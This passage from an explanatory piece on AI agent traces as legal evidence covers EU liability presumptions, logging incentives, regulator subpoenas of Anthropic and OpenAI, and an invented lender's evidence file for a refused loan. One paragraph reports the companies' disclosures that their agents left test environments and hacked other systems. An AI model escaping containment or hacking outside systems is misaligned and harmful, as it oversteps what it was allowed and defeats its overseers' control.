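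If the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

Read on its own, Article 9 seems to give companies a reason to keep fewer records, because a company can't disclose a record it never made. But the directive also requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Its recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. For stand-alone AI systems, this incentive to keep records will be weak at first, because the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027.

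Above the legal minimum, the incentive depends on the product. Let *d* be the chance that a full log would prove a defect when somebody sues, and *p* the chance that a court would presume one without the log. A manufacturer that cared only about winning lawsuits would keep the log if

*d* < *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 40%. A careful maker of household robots whose logs would prove a defect in 10% of claims gains by keeping them, while a careless maker whose logs would do so in 70% of claims is better off without them. The directive would therefore give the strongest incentive to keep logs to the companies whose logs are least likely to prove a defect. Nobody yet knows how willing judges will be to use the presumptions. To give the careless maker a reason to keep logs, lawmakers have to require them or make the consequences of not having them worse.

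US federal procedure has a similar weakness. A court can tell a jury to assume that a party's lost electronic data was unfavorable to that party only if the party had a duty to preserve the data for litigation and destroyed it to keep it from the other side. Routine deletion after 14 days, before anyone has complained, usually won't lead to that instruction.

None of this would help the refused applicant much. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and under its recitals, discrimination alone does not trigger liability either. The European Commission proposed a companion law that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in other kinds of claim, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on her right to a copy of her personal data and on whatever disclosure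 her national court allows.

### What authorities want from Anthropic and OpenAI

A regulator can often demand records before anyone sues. In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

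The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's public statements matter as much as its systems' actions. If the lender's website promises that "a person carefully reviews every refusal", a regulator with similar powers could compare that promise with the 41 seconds recorded at event 10, using traces that engineers collected to find slow steps as evidence about the lender's advertising.

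By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after each company disclosed that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web described the request and some lawyers' argument that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

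The public doesn't yet know which logs, if any, the companies have handed over, so we can't tell from the inquiries whether agent traces work well as evidence. But such requests can extend far beyond one run. An authority that asks about safeguards will want test results, records of who approved a test, and reports of earlier incidents. In the lender's case, these would be the fault reports and approval rates that no single applicant's trace contains.

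### The lender's evidence file

Suppose the applicant's complaint reaches a court and the lender decides to produce everything relevant. The file would contain most of the records recommended in the earlier examples, plus statements from people who can explain them.

**Invented example: the evidence file for the refused loan**

| Item | What it helps to establish | Likely challenge | Best available answer |
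|---|---|---|---|
| Statement from the engineer who runs the recorder | How the harness makes each entry, and its known gaps | The engineer works for the lender | Let the applicant's expert inspect the recorder |
| The twelve events, with fingerprints and outside timestamps | What the agent did and when | The harness may have written false entries or missed some | Compare them with the credit bureau's and mail service's records |
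| Custody log | Who copied the record, and when | Someone could have changed it before the first copy | Match the copy to a fingerprint an outsider already held |
| Last year's lending policy and the current one | That the agent applied the wrong policy | The model may have received a different text | Match the old policy to the input of event 9 |
| Full input and output of event 9 | The grounds the model gave | The stated grounds may not be the real cause | Replays |
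| Approval, the officer's authority and the text displayed | Who approved the refusal, and what they could see | A click doesn't prove that anyone read the file | The officer's testimony, and workload that day |
| Replay results | Whether the current policy would have changed the outcome | The lender chose what to vary, or the model has changed | Let an independent expert repeat and extend the replays |
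| Fault reports for the document store | Whether the lender already knew of the problem | Some reports are missing, or the lender searched too narrowly | The search terms, and an index that an outsider holds |
| Retention settings and deletion log | What no longer exists, and why | The lender deleted evidence after the complaint | The dated order that suspended deletion |
| The letter as sent | What the lender told the applicant | It may never have arrived | The mail service's delivery record |

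The replay results need live expert testimony more than anything else in the file does. The twelve events record what happened, but the replays support an opinion about what would have happened under a different policy, and the applicant's lawyer will want to question whoever designed the replays. If the lender uses a model to choose the variations or interpret the results, it will also have to defend that model's reliability.

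The lender can remove the name of the applicant's landlord from her bank statements without weakening the evidence. But if she claims discrimination, the lender will also need to include comparable refusals and approvals from other applicants' records in the file.

The lender's lawyers will probably be most reluctant to include the fault reports. If the earliest is from the week after the refusal, it supports the lender's claim that it didn't know about the old policy. If an engineer reported the problem two months before the applicant applied, the lender let the agent keep refusing people after a warning, and she has a much better case than the trace alone would give her.
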